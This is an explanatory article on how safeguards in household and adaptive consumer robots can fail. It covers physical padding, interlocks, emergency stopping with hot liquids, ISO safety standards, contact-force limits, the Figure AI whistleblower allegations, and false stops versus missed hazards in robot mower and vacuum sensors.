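# How safety interlocks and behaviour rules fail in adaptive consumer robots

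## What protects people from a household robot, and what changes when the robot adapts

A household robot senses its surroundings and moves around a home, or handles things in it, mostly without a person steering. Vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers are the common kinds. Since late 2025, companies have also offered humanoids for the home, which have legs, arms and hands and take spoken requests. These robots can hurt people by hitting, pinching or cutting them, falling on them, or dropping things on them. Makers guard against this with weak motors, padding, mechanisms that stop dangerous motions, and rules about what the robot may do.

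Manufacturers design and test a household robot's safeguards before selling it, but the robot keeps changing afterwards. It maps the house, stores its owners' preferences, learns new chores and downloads software updates. A robot whose behaviour changes in these ways after sale is an adaptive robot. The safeguards it left the factory with may no longer suit it after a year in someone's kitchen.

### The robots and the homes they enter

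NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, gives an idea of how far the newer kind has come. Merritt (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and does simple jobs such as unloading a dishwasher and watering plants. The first owners' robots can do only basic tasks on their own, and 1X blocks cooking altogether at the start, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For a chore the robot has not learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely with a virtual-reality headset. Even with a human operator, the earlier version that the Wall Street Journal tried in 2025 took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, according to Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested*.

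NEO is one of several humanoid robots. Unitree ships a humanoid called the R1 for $4,900, and Figure AI put its Figure 03 into homes for early trials in late 2025, according to a product-liability lawyer's overview on Mondaq. Tesla's Optimus is not on sale yet, and Tesla now aims to deliver it to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Sprout, a child-sized humanoid from Fauna Robotics, is more a platform for developers than a family appliance, but Fauna has published how its protections work in detail that few other companies have matched.

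In a factory, much of the protection is outside the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work cell where a light curtain, which is a row of beams, detects anyone stepping through, and a chain of certified components then signals the humanoid to stop. Designers place such a curtain far enough away that the robot can stop before a person reaches it. A kitchen has no light curtain, no room for that stopping distance and no trained operator. The Robot Report contrasts the trained personnel of a warehouse with the consumers, children and pets of a home. Homes also have visitors, who may not know how the robot works.

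The objects in a home are also less orderly. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that whether a motion is safe can depend on what a container holds or which cord has caught on which handle. Even a robot that knows every object in the room may face a combination that nobody tested.

### A toddler, a hot drink and the layers of protection

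Suppose a home robot is carrying a mug of tea across the living room when a toddler steps in front of it. Tsai and colleagues use almost the same example, with a person or a dog in the way. This kind of accident already happens without robots. The review *Burns in Early Childhood* reports that scalds from hot liquids are the main kind of burn in children up to six. According to *Comparison of accidental pediatric scald burns in a tertiary care center*, spill burns usually happen when a child gets in the way of an adult carrying hot fluids or plays with a filled utensil.

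The bottom layer of protection is the robot's body. 1X's *NEO* page lists a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg), a soft polymer lattice around the hardware, covered joints that leave no gap for a finger, and tendon drives with little inertia. The Fauna Robotics Team (2026), in *Fauna Sprout*, describes a robot 1.07 m tall and 22.7 kg in weight, with soft panels, limited joint torque and a fingertip grip of at most 12 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.2 kg bag of flour. Padding and low mass need no sensor and no decision, so they still work when everything above them has crashed. (The grip limit is a partial exception, since Fauna sets it in software.)

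Low mass gives only limited protection, because the energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. NEO carries about 29 joules at its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and about 577 joules, roughly twenty times as much, at its listed top running speed of 6.2 metres per second. Something else has to limit its speed indoors. The padding may spare the toddler a bruise, but it doesn't protect the toddler from the tea.

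Hardware interlocks are the next layer above the body. An interlock blocks or stops a motion unless a stated condition holds. For example, a mower's blade turns only while the mower is on the ground. For the robot with the mug, the condition would be a clear path, and a distance sensor would check it. According to BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to a 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, a moving robot should stop safely when it senses an obstacle and keep to speed limits that depend on the task.

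When an interlock acts, it should bring the robot into a safe state, the condition that designers want it to enter after a fault or a hazard. This usually means standing still with the motors off, which suits a vacuum cleaner. But a two-legged robot may fall over if its motors cut out, and a robot carrying a full mug may spill it if it stops too fast. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, measured the effect of stopping on a laboratory arm carrying water. In one of their tests, a fast stop that took no account of the liquid lasted 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26 degrees. A stop that accounted for sloshing lasted 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5 degrees. Their container was 80 mm wide, so by their formula (the radius times the tangent of the tilt) the water rose about 20 mm up the wall in the fast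 stop and 3.5 mm in the slower one. A walking robot with a teacup would give different numbers from a fixed arm with a plain cylinder, but it would face the same conflict, because the quickest stop to avoid bumping a child can spill hot tea on the child.

The next layer is safety-rated control software, which keeps speed, force and position within limits while the robot moves. "Safety-rated" means that the maker has shown, against a recognised standard, that dangerous failures are rare enough. Running the safety software separately from the main computer helps a good deal. Sprout has a safety subsystem on its own small processors, linked to obstacle sensors, and it keeps enforcing limits when the application software fails. But separation alone does not make a system safety-rated. In the factory study, the humanoid's onboard computer is not safety-rated hardware, so the researchers make no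 certified safety claim for the controller they run on it. The certified parts in that study are outside the robot, whereas a home robot has to carry all its protection with it.

This software can slow the robot near the toddler as the gap between them narrows. It works with distances, speeds and forces, but doesn't account for the heat of the tea.

Behaviour rules can cover hazards that no force limit describes, such as heat. A behaviour rule is a requirement on what the robot may or must do in a situation, written in code, logic or ordinary language, and a set of such rules is a protocol. Examples are "Do not carry hot drinks near children", NEO's initial ban on cooking, and a ban on entering rooms the owner has declared off limits. To follow the rule about hot drinks, the robot must recognise a child, recognise a hot drink and judge what "near" means. It can get any of these wrong even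 when every motor and sensor works.

The top layer is the policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In many newer robots it is, or includes, a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Sprout's policies for walking, kneeling and crawling are narrower. Each takes recent joint and motion readings and its own previous actions and outputs targets for the joints, while simpler controllers underneath cap the current and power. Fauna trained these policies with simulated disturbances and rewarded them for staying stable while yielding to outside forces, so some caution is built into the movement itself.

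That caution could help the toddler more than any brake, since a well-trained policy might wait until the child has passed, or put the mug down. But it is only a tendency, which nothing in the policy guarantees. It is also narrow so far. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) observes that robot safety today largely covers only physical matters such as collision avoidance, and argues for training wider limits into the model, much as developers do with chat assistants.

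Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, trace these layers to separate traditions, which dealt first with failing parts, then with the force of contact, and most recently with bad decisions by a machine with nothing broken. They stress that no tradition replaces another, so even a robot with excellent judgement still needs its mechanical interlocks and soft contact.

### Three questions for any safeguard

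Tsai and colleagues trace the steps between a requirement such as "do not scald anyone" and a child who is in fact unharmed. Someone turns the requirement people have in mind into a rule, a cost function or a training signal. The robot then gathers evidence, an action passes the check, and the arm moves. The rule may leave out the dog, the observation behind the approval may be out of date, or the arm may not move as predicted. A passed check therefore shows only that an action met one version of the requirement, on the evidence available at that moment.

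It helps to ask three things of every safeguard.

A safeguard is misspecified when the condition it checks differs from the safety requirement people intended. For example, a living-room rule may cover "people", but a detector trained mostly on standing adults can miss a crawling child. Similarly, checking that the path is clear is not enough when the danger is a full mug.

Does it detect that condition in time? At 1.4 metres per second, each tenth of a second of delay brings the robot 14 cm closer to the child. The delay runs from the child's first step to the first change in the robot's motion, and slow image processing adds to it just as slow brakes do.

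Is its response safe? The sloshing tests are the plainest case, since the stop itself creates the second hazard.

Tsai and colleagues group the same concerns under two headings: whether the active constraints still match what safety requires, and whether the robot still has a workable way to satisfy them. Their position paper relies largely on thought experiments, with some support from robot trials, so it explains how protection can fail but not how often it fails in homes. Its most useful point for the toddler example may be that the questions depend on each other. The robot can stop gently only if it saw the child early enough, and it will choose to do so only if it has some representation of the tea.

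### How a robot changes after the sale

A robot's behaviour may change because it sees something new, because it has stored something, or because someone has retrained its model. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish these causes. Only training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and new weights need validation before release. Memory can change the robot's next action without retraining. For example, a robot that remembers where the mugs go may take a different route past a child, even though its weights are the same. The lawyer on Mondaq conflates memory and training in describing a home humanoid's design as a network that "rewrites itself through interaction with its environment".

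The changes come in several kinds:

- Maps and thresholds shift with use. A vacuum cleaner redraws its floor plan when the sofa moves, and 1X lists continuous AI-based calibration for NEO. A threshold, such as how hard a bump must be to count as a collision, can drift in the same way.
- Owners change settings, for instance which rooms are out of bounds, when chores happen or how fast the robot goes.
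- People teach it tasks. A 1X employee can guide NEO through a chore it does not know, and owners can steer it themselves with a phone and a headset.
- It keeps a memory of the household. NEO stores information to personalise its help, which may include habits and preferences that nobody thought of as safety settings.
- Developers fine-tune the model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples. SMARTmania reports that every guided session with NEO also improves the underlying model, so a lesson in one home can end up changing robots in others.
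- The maker sends updates over the internet. These can replace the policy, the rules or the control software, possibly across a whole fleet at once. Feng and colleagues put update channels in a layer of their own, together with remote training and shared data, because a fault that enters there can surface much later as a physical movement.

These changes affect some layers more than others. Apart from wear, padding stays as thick as it was when the robot was sold, and a download can't make an arm heavier. A software limit, such as Sprout's 12 newtons, can change when the software does. Rules and policies are affected most, but they are also the only layers that can take into account that the tea is hot.

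For an adaptive robot, a fourth question is whether the answers to the other three still hold after the robot's behaviour changes. They can stop holding even if nobody alters a safeguard. Suppose the maker tests the robot's fast stop with the drink 3 cm below the rim. With a container and a stop like those in the laboratory test, the liquid climbs 2 cm and stays in. Over some weeks the robot learns that one parent likes a full mug and starts pouring to 1 cm below the rim. The sensor, the stopping routine and the rule about children are unchanged. The next time the toddler steps out, the robot detects the child and stops as fast as it did in the test, but the drink spills.

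## How designers decide what a safeguard must do

The full mug spills when the robot stops because its maker tested the stop on the assumption that a drink would sit 3 cm below the rim. Assumptions like this come out of a risk assessment, in which the maker works out who could get hurt, how badly and how often, and then what the robot must do about it. Makers do this before they sell the robot, and other rules govern what must happen when the robot changes afterwards.

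### From a list of hazards to a specification

The general method comes from ISO 12100, a standard for all kinds of machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the standard behind BSI's consumer guide, applies the method to robots that work close to people. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. The robot that carries tea past a toddler can illustrate the steps.

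The designers begin by listing hazards, because a hazard left off the list gets a safeguard only by chance. ISO 13482 has an annex of typical hazards, but makers must not treat it as complete. They must also consider wrong decisions by the robot, differences in what users know and can physically do, uncertainty about the objects it handles, and people or animals that move unexpectedly, for example by jumping in front of it from a higher level. A toddler sliding off the sofa into the robot's path closely matches that last example. For the tea task, the list would include a collision, a scald, a broken mug and the robot falling on the child.

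Next, designers estimate how severe and how likely each harm is. Severity ranges from a bruised shin to a scald that can scar a child for life. Likelihood depends on how often the robot carries hot drinks, how often a child crosses its path, and whether the child could get out of the way. For a new kind of product, these estimates are partly guesses because there are few accident records. ISO lets the maker choose the estimation method case by case, but a maker who uses numbers from elsewhere has to show that they apply. There is also no universal threshold for acceptable risk, which depends on what the robot does and for whom.

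Once the designers have the estimates, they first try to remove the hazard. They could give the robot a cup with a locking lid, or build an arm too weak to hurt anyone. If the hazard is gone, the robot doesn't need a sensor to detect it. But the hazard is often part of the job, such as when a user wants tea in an open mug.

Where a hazard remains, designers add safeguards and use the assessment to specify what each one must do. ISO 13482 describes many of them as zones around the robot. When a person enters the "safeguarded space", the robot must respond, for example by slowing down, changing course or limiting its force. When a person enters the "protective stop space", it must come to an orderly stop.

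Suppose the robot walks at 1.4 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to detect the child, and then brakes evenly over one second to avoid spilling the tea. It covers 28 cm before braking and 70 cm while braking. A child walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers another 1.2 m in that time, so the stopping zone has to reach about 2.2 m ahead. If the robot has already slowed to 0.7 metres per second, braking at the same rate takes half as long and the zone shrinks to about 1 m. Without an outer zone where it slows down, the robot would need the larger stopping zone and would halt whenever anyone stood in the same half of the living room.

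Warnings deal with the remaining risk. BSI lists what makers should supply, including clearly marked controls, a detailed manual in the language of the country of sale, and warnings about weight limits and power supply. Warnings come last because they work only if someone reads them, remembers them and is in the room, and some of the people at risk, such as toddlers, can't read.

Finally, the maker has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or if a safeguard has added a hazard of its own, as the fast stop does, the maker has to repeat the process. ISO distinguishes verification, which shows that the robot meets its specified requirements, from validation, which shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A stop that takes one second, as specified, passes verification. Only a validation test with a realistic drink and a realistic household would reveal that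 the specification didn't account for the tea, so validation is the main chance to catch a misspecified safeguard before sale.

### Misuse that a maker has to expect

Makers must also look for hazards from foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour. Without trying to defeat a safeguard, a child might ride on a robot vacuum, someone might hang a shopping bag on a humanoid's outstretched arm, or a guest might hand the humanoid a hot pan because the owner isn't there to explain that it doesn't carry hot things.

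A sentence in the manual does little about most of these problems. A printed weight limit helps the owner who loads a robot's tray, but it doesn't protect a child who sits on a robot vacuum. To protect the child, designers have to make the robot strong enough to bear the weight, or stop it from driving off under an unexpected load.

How much a maker should be expected to foresee is a matter of judgement. Few assessors would expect a maker to protect an owner who opens the casing and rewires the stop circuit. It is much easier to predict that an owner will tape over a sensor that keeps stopping the robot for no reason.

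Robots that take spoken requests make this judgement harder. An owner can misuse a vacuum cleaner in a limited number of ways, but people will eventually ask a humanoid to do almost anything they can think of. 1X's initial ban on cooking narrows NEO's intended use, but designers can predict that someone will ask NEO for a cup of tea, so the assessment has to cover that request as well as the ban. ISO's companion guide, *Robotics: Application of ISO 13482, Part 2*, gives extra help to makers with little experience of assessing and reducing risk.

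### What ISO 13482 covers, and what it leaves open

The 2014 edition covers three types of "personal care robot". Mobile servant robots travel around and handle objects or exchange information, physical assistant robots support a person's own movements, and person carriers transport people. A home humanoid counts as a mobile servant robot. The edition excludes toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, robots that fly or travel on water, and any robot that travels faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 metres per second (about 22 km/h), so read literally, the standard would not cover NEO if 1X let it run that fast.

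ISO is revising the standard. According to BSI, the market for service robots was at an early stage in 2014 and experience of real use was limited, so the first edition paid too little attention to the needs of particular robot types. A draft that went out for comment, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), widens the scope to service robots in homes and businesses, drops person carriers, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. It excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that already fall under their own appliance standards, so the commonest household robots follow different documents. It may also do less for the dog. The 2014 edition extends to domestic animals and property where appropriate, while the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety". (For legged robots that have to balance actively, ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, aimed at industry.)

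The final draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics*, reached formal approval in July 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. Until the revision is published, the 2014 edition, which ISO last confirmed in 2020, remains current.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the main difficulty. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot changes what people do, and they in turn change what it perceives and does next, so safety is "not a fixed property of the machine alone". The standard covers hazard identification and intended use, and the related guidance mentions hazards such as unpredictability and wrong decisions. But Lee objects to the lack of binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise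 between a robot and the people who live with it.

He also asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, but the working groups that write the standard don't systematically include them. Designers can't solve the problem by limiting the robot to tidy rooms and healthy adults, because few homes meet those conditions.

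ISO has a separate report of tests for these robots, *Robotics: Application of ISO 13482, Part 1*, and the 2024 draft has an annex of performance requirements for safety functions that makers must follow, so it would go too far to say that the whole standard has "no test methods". It is also odd to ask ISO for enforcement, because its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Lee's narrower complaint still holds, though, because under the report of tests the maker chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment. If that assessment didn't consider that a family might start filling mugs to the brim, the tests won't cover it.

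### How often a safeguard may fail

A specification also has to state how reliably a safeguard must work. Machinery designers use the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, which run from a (the least demanding) to e. The standard defines each level by the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves a safeguard unable to do its job, as when a distance sensor gets stuck on "clear". A sensor stuck on "blocked" only stops the robot from moving, so that failure doesn't count towards the rate.

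| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures per year among a million robots running 1,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The border between levels c and d is one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that runs 1,000 hours a year, a little under three hours a day, would take a thousand years on average to fail dangerously. But a million such robots together run a billion hours a year, so they may have about 1,000 dangerous failures a year. This rate applies to a single safety function. If a robot has separate functions for stopping, limiting its speed and limiting its grip, their rates add up.

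Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because an injury happens only if a person gets in the way before someone notices the fault or a self-test catches it. If that happened after one failure in a hundred, the 1,000 failures would lead to ten accidents. Frequent self-tests help a good deal because they shorten the time a robot walks around with a dead sensor.

Designers choose a level by going back to the risk estimates. ISO 13849-1 has a simple decision chart based on how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. If a vacuum cleaner nudges an adult's ankle, the injury is slight, the exposure is frequent and the adult can easily move away, so the chart gives level b. A scald is a serious injury, and a toddler who is often nearby and can't dodge it brings the level to e. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 uses similar factors,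 namely severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance.

These rates count only failures of the safeguard itself, so a safeguard that works perfectly but was specified wrongly does not raise them. Learned perception also fits the scheme badly. If a camera system misses one child in 10,000, and a child crosses the robot's path once an hour, the system will average 100 misses per million hours even when no part is broken, which puts it at the very bottom of level a.

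### How hard a robot may touch someone

Some contact between robots and people at home is unavoidable, and some is useful, as when a robot hands over a cup. Designers therefore also need a limit on how hard the robot may hit someone if the other safeguards fail. For industrial robots that share space with workers, the best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the new edition of the industrial standard incorporates this specification, so designers of new installations now use ISO 10218-2:2025. The figures below are from the 2016 specification.

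The calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring between two masses. When robot and person close at speed v, the energy that the spring has to absorb is ½mv². Here m is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the person (m₁) and of the robot (m₂) as m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

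v = F / √(km)

For an adult's chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows a force of 140 newtons if the robot pins the person against something, and 280 newtons in a brief blow from which the body can recoil. It assumes the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass of the chest and arm is then 8 kg, and the speed limit for a brief blow is 280 / √(25,000 × 8), or about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half a normal walking pace.

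A whole robot walking into someone is a harder case. If NEO's 30 kg struck an adult's chest as one rigid mass, the reduced mass would be about 17 kg and the speed limit about 0.43 metres per second, less than a third of NEO's listed walking speed. Padding raises the limit by softening the contact, but it would have to compress by about 11 cm to allow the full 1.4 metres per second. This is closer to a worst case than a prediction, because a real humanoid's joints yield and it may strike only with a forearm. Even so, a soft cover alone is probably not enough at walking speed. Grip force is easier to keep within limits. Sprout's cap of 12 newtons at the fingertip is less than a tenth of the 140 newtons that the specification allows for pinning an adult's hand.

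All these numbers are for adults. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. The specification uses the 75th percentile of the readings, so most volunteers felt pain before the pressure reached the limit. The force limits come from a review of older literature. They are meant for workers, who are adults, know that the robot is there and have some training.

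Nobody has an equivalent set for toddlers. When ISO published ISO 13482 in 2014, it noted that there were no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts, and that future editions might include numbers for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Both that edition and ISO's 2024 draft tell makers who use certain standard body measurements and safety distances to consider whether the figures suit elderly people and children, but leave makers to find better ones.

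Changing only the weight in the formula to a child's makes matters worse. Using 10 kg instead of 40 kg lowers the reduced mass to 5 kg and raises the permitted speed to 0.79 metres per second. The formula would then allow the robot to move faster near a toddler than near an adult, because a light body is knocked away more easily. The force limit and the stiffness would also have to change, but the values for children are missing.

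Height matters too, because an arm that meets an adult at the hip can meet a two-year-old in the head. The arm that was just acceptable against the chest at 0.63 metres per second would produce about 420 newtons against the forehead, using adult values (a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre and a head of 4.4 kg). ISO/TS 15066 sets a limit of 130 newtons for pinning an adult's forehead and makes no extra allowance for brief blows, because robots are not supposed to strike the head at all. The adult chest limit is therefore probably the wrong starting point for a home with small children.

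### The allegations against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, alleges in a California lawsuit that the humanoid robot maker neglected much of this process. He sued the company on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

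Gruendel alleges that when he joined in 2024 he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his legal complaint, in which he says the chief executive and the chief engineer disliked written product requirements, which a risk assessment is supposed to produce. He says that in July 2025 he measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit and found a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

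In the complaint, Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped the work of certifying the emergency stop, the button that lets a person halt a robot at once. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds his claim that the company removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked its look. If the first allegation is true, the robot may still have had a working stop button, but without the evidence of how often it fails that a performance level is meant to provide.

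Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, citing a change in business direction, according to his complaint. He had received a raise weeks earlier. The French law firm DDG explains in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) why the dates matter. Under one of the California laws he relies on, a dismissal within 90 days of a protected complaint counts as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial, as Thubron reported in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

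Figure had not yet filed its response when Kalil wrote about the case in late 2025. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public since, though such cases can end without public notice. For now, the impact figures come from only one side. Press reports of the complaint give neither the striking mass nor the stiffness of what the robot hit, so readers can't use the contact formula to check them. The tests involved the Figure 02, an earlier model than the Figure 03 the company took into homes. A trial might not establish how hard the robots hit either, because the jury would have to decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel and could do that without determining the force.

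## Sensor interlocks: missed hazards, false stops and owners who disable them

Force limits protect people once a robot has touched them. An interlock has to prevent the contact or end it quickly, which requires a sensor. No sensor measures danger directly, so designers pick a measurable proxy for it. A mower can't detect that a child is about to lose a finger, so its designers might make the blades stop whenever the housing rises off the wheels.

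A robot mower's lift sensor uses lifting as a stand-in for someone reaching the blades, and the two don't always match. If a small hand slides under the mower without lifting it, the blades keep turning, which is a missed hazard. A false stop happens when the mower bounces over a molehill and the sensor stops the blades. Missed hazards can injure people directly, and false stops can lead to injuries by giving owners a reason to disable the sensor.

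### What the sensors measure

The front of a robot vacuum cleaner or the housing of a robot mower can shift slightly, and hitting something solid shifts it far enough to trigger a bumper switch. The switch works for both a chair leg and a shin because both push back, so it doesn't have to distinguish between them. It misses anything that pushes back too little or lies low enough to pass underneath.

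An amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) mower standard, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), allows a mower to push with up to 260 newtons in the first half-second after impact and 130 newtons after that. These match the ISO/TS 15066 limits for an adult's lower leg. An earlier amendment, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), requires the contact surface to be within 15 cm of the ground. At that height the mower hits an adult's ankle, but it could hit the head of a baby lying on the grass. The 260 newtons allowed is twice the ISO/TS 15066 limit for an adult's forehead.

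Once the bumper triggers, the mower has to stop its wheels before the object can reach the blades. The standard limits the stopping time to D/v, where D is the distance from the front edge to the blades and v is the mower's speed. If D is 15 cm and v is half a metre per second, the limit is 0.3 seconds. The blades may keep turning, because the mower is supposed to back away and carry on cutting. They must stop only if something is still pressing on the bumper after three seconds, and none of these responses occur if a limb slips under the bumper without triggering it.

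Lift and tilt sensors detect when someone picks up the mower. A lift sensor typically senses the housing moving relative to the wheels, and a tilt sensor measures the angle to the horizontal. Slopes make the tilt threshold hard to choose. Consumer NZ's *How we test robot lawn mowers* (2025) includes a 19° slope, and a mower that has to work there can't shut down at 15°. But if a child tips up a 60 cm mower by 19° on flat ground, its front edge rises almost 20 cm, which leaves plenty of room for a hand. The lift sensor therefore has to trigger earlier. According to BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British committee voted against the European mower standard because it thought 60° was too large an angle for the lift sensor to operate at.

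Even when a lift sensor triggers correctly, the blades may stop too late. A Slovenian edition of the European rules, SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), allows the blades two seconds to stop after a lift or tilt signal. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 20 cm in 0.2 seconds.

A robot with a camera can react before any contact. Typically, a neural network scores how closely each part of the image resembles the people in its training pictures, and the robot stops if a score passes a threshold. This resemblance is a stand-in for a person being there, so a coat on a chair may score high and a child half hidden by a blanket may score low.

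The IEC lets a mower rely on a non-contact sensor instead of a bumper if the mower avoids an upright, rigid, non-metallic cylinder 25 mm wide and about 150 mm tall. The cylinder has to match the background in colour and the air in temperature, so it lacks the bright clothes and body heat that can make a real child easier to detect. But a baby's forearm lying on the lawn is only a few centimetres high, so a sensor that scans 10 cm above the grass could detect the cylinder and miss the arm.

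Camera mowers also use a proxy, the colour green, to judge where the garden ends. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that two models in a German consumer test had trouble where the border around the lawn was too narrow. One repeatedly tried to get onto the neighbour's lawn, and apparently only the fence stopped it. Its camera may have been working correctly, since the neighbour's lawn was also green.

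A robot vacuum has cliff sensors on its underside to keep it from driving down the stairs. Each one shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back. Much less light comes back from a stairwell than from a floor close below. A black carpet also returns very little because it absorbs the light, so the sensor falsely detects a drop.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a cliff sensor sits 2 cm above the floor and the next stair is 18 cm below the floor. In a simple model, the returned light falls with the square of the distance, so the stair, ten times as far from the sensor, returns a hundredth as much light as the same surface would at floor level. If a pale floor returns 80 units, a pale stair returns 0.8. Suppose also that a black rug returns 2 units and that dust on the sensor's window can block 60 percent of the light.

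| Under the sensor | Light returned | Stops below 0.5 | Stops below 1.5 | Stops below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale floor | 80 | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| Black rug, clean sensor | 2 | drives on | drives on | false stop |
| Black rug, dusty sensor | 0.8 | drives on | false stop | false stop |
| Pale stair, clean sensor | 0.8 | missed hazard | stops | stops |

The dusty rug and the stair return the same amount of light, so no threshold can separate them. The designer can only choose whether the robot refuses the rug or risks falling down the stairs. Both mistakes seem to occur in real products. Owners of Roborock and Wyze vacuums complain that their robots refuse dark rugs. Tapo, another maker, warns that its robots may fall because the cliff sensor cannot detect drops on black floors. It advises owners with such floors to block the stairs before the robot builds its map, then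 mark no-go zones. Tapo doesn't explain the cause, but it could be a low threshold.

Failing to detect a drop is worse than leaving a rug uncleaned, so designers have good reason to err towards stopping. The same applies to detecting people. If hitting someone is a thousand times worse than stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop whenever the chance that a person is there exceeds about one in a thousand, which means it will often stop for objects such as coats.

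Even a tiny error rate can cause frequent false stops, because sensors take so many readings. A sensor that takes ten readings a second takes 36,000 in an hour-long run. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false stop, the average is 0.36 false stops per run, or about one every three runs. The robot can reduce this by waiting for two low readings in a row, provided the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely. The chance of two consecutive errors is then 1 in 10 billion, and a false stop happens about once in 280,000 runs. Waiting for the second reading delays a stop by a tenth of a second, during which a vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 3 cm.

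This calculation doesn't hold for a dark rug. The rug is still black a tenth of a second later, so every repeat reading is wrong for the same reason as the first. Extra cliff sensors of the same kind don't help much either, since they all misread the rug together.

An average error rate can also hide the fact that a few homes have all the errors. Suppose one home in a thousand has a dark living-room rug that accounts for 1 percent of the robot's readings, and there are no other errors. Across all homes, 1 reading in 100,000 is wrong, as before. The owner with the rug gets about 360 wrong readings in every run, all in the same spot, and the other 999 owners never have a false stop. That one robot is close to useless in the living room even though the maker's test figures look excellent.

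Missed hazards cluster in the same way, so a mower that fails to detect a flat-lying arm once will probably fail the next time too. To measure the force of a mower's bump, testers following the standard drive it into a steel plate five times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation, but repeating the plate test doesn't show whether the mower can detect an arm.

### Dummy limbs and the mower standard

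Stiftung Warentest, Germany's leading consumer testing organisation, has tested several generations of robot mowers on dummy limbs. All eight models it tested in 2018 recognised a standing child as an obstacle, The Star reported, but two did not stop for a crawling child and drove over the dummy feet. No model got an overall grade above "satisfactory", because the testers took half a point off every one for safety.

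The European standard had no test with a kneeling child's foot until 2020, when CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, added one in an amendment, *Safety of household and similar appliances*. For an adult's foot and a standing child's foot, testers push a probe under the edge of a stationary mower and check that it can't enter the path of the blades, so the result depends on little more than the shape of the housing. In the kneeling test, the mower drives at the foot with its blades running, so the result also depends on the sensors, software and brakes.

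In the IEC version of the kneeling test, testers place the probe's foot in up to ten positions, with its toe pointing towards the mower, and leave it there for up to 20 seconds or until the mower moves away or shuts down. The foot must never touch a turning blade. A note suggests a spike on the probe's knee to keep it from moving. A real child's leg isn't fixed to the lawn, so it might roll along in front of the bumper without pushing back enough to trigger it, or the child might pull the leg away in time.

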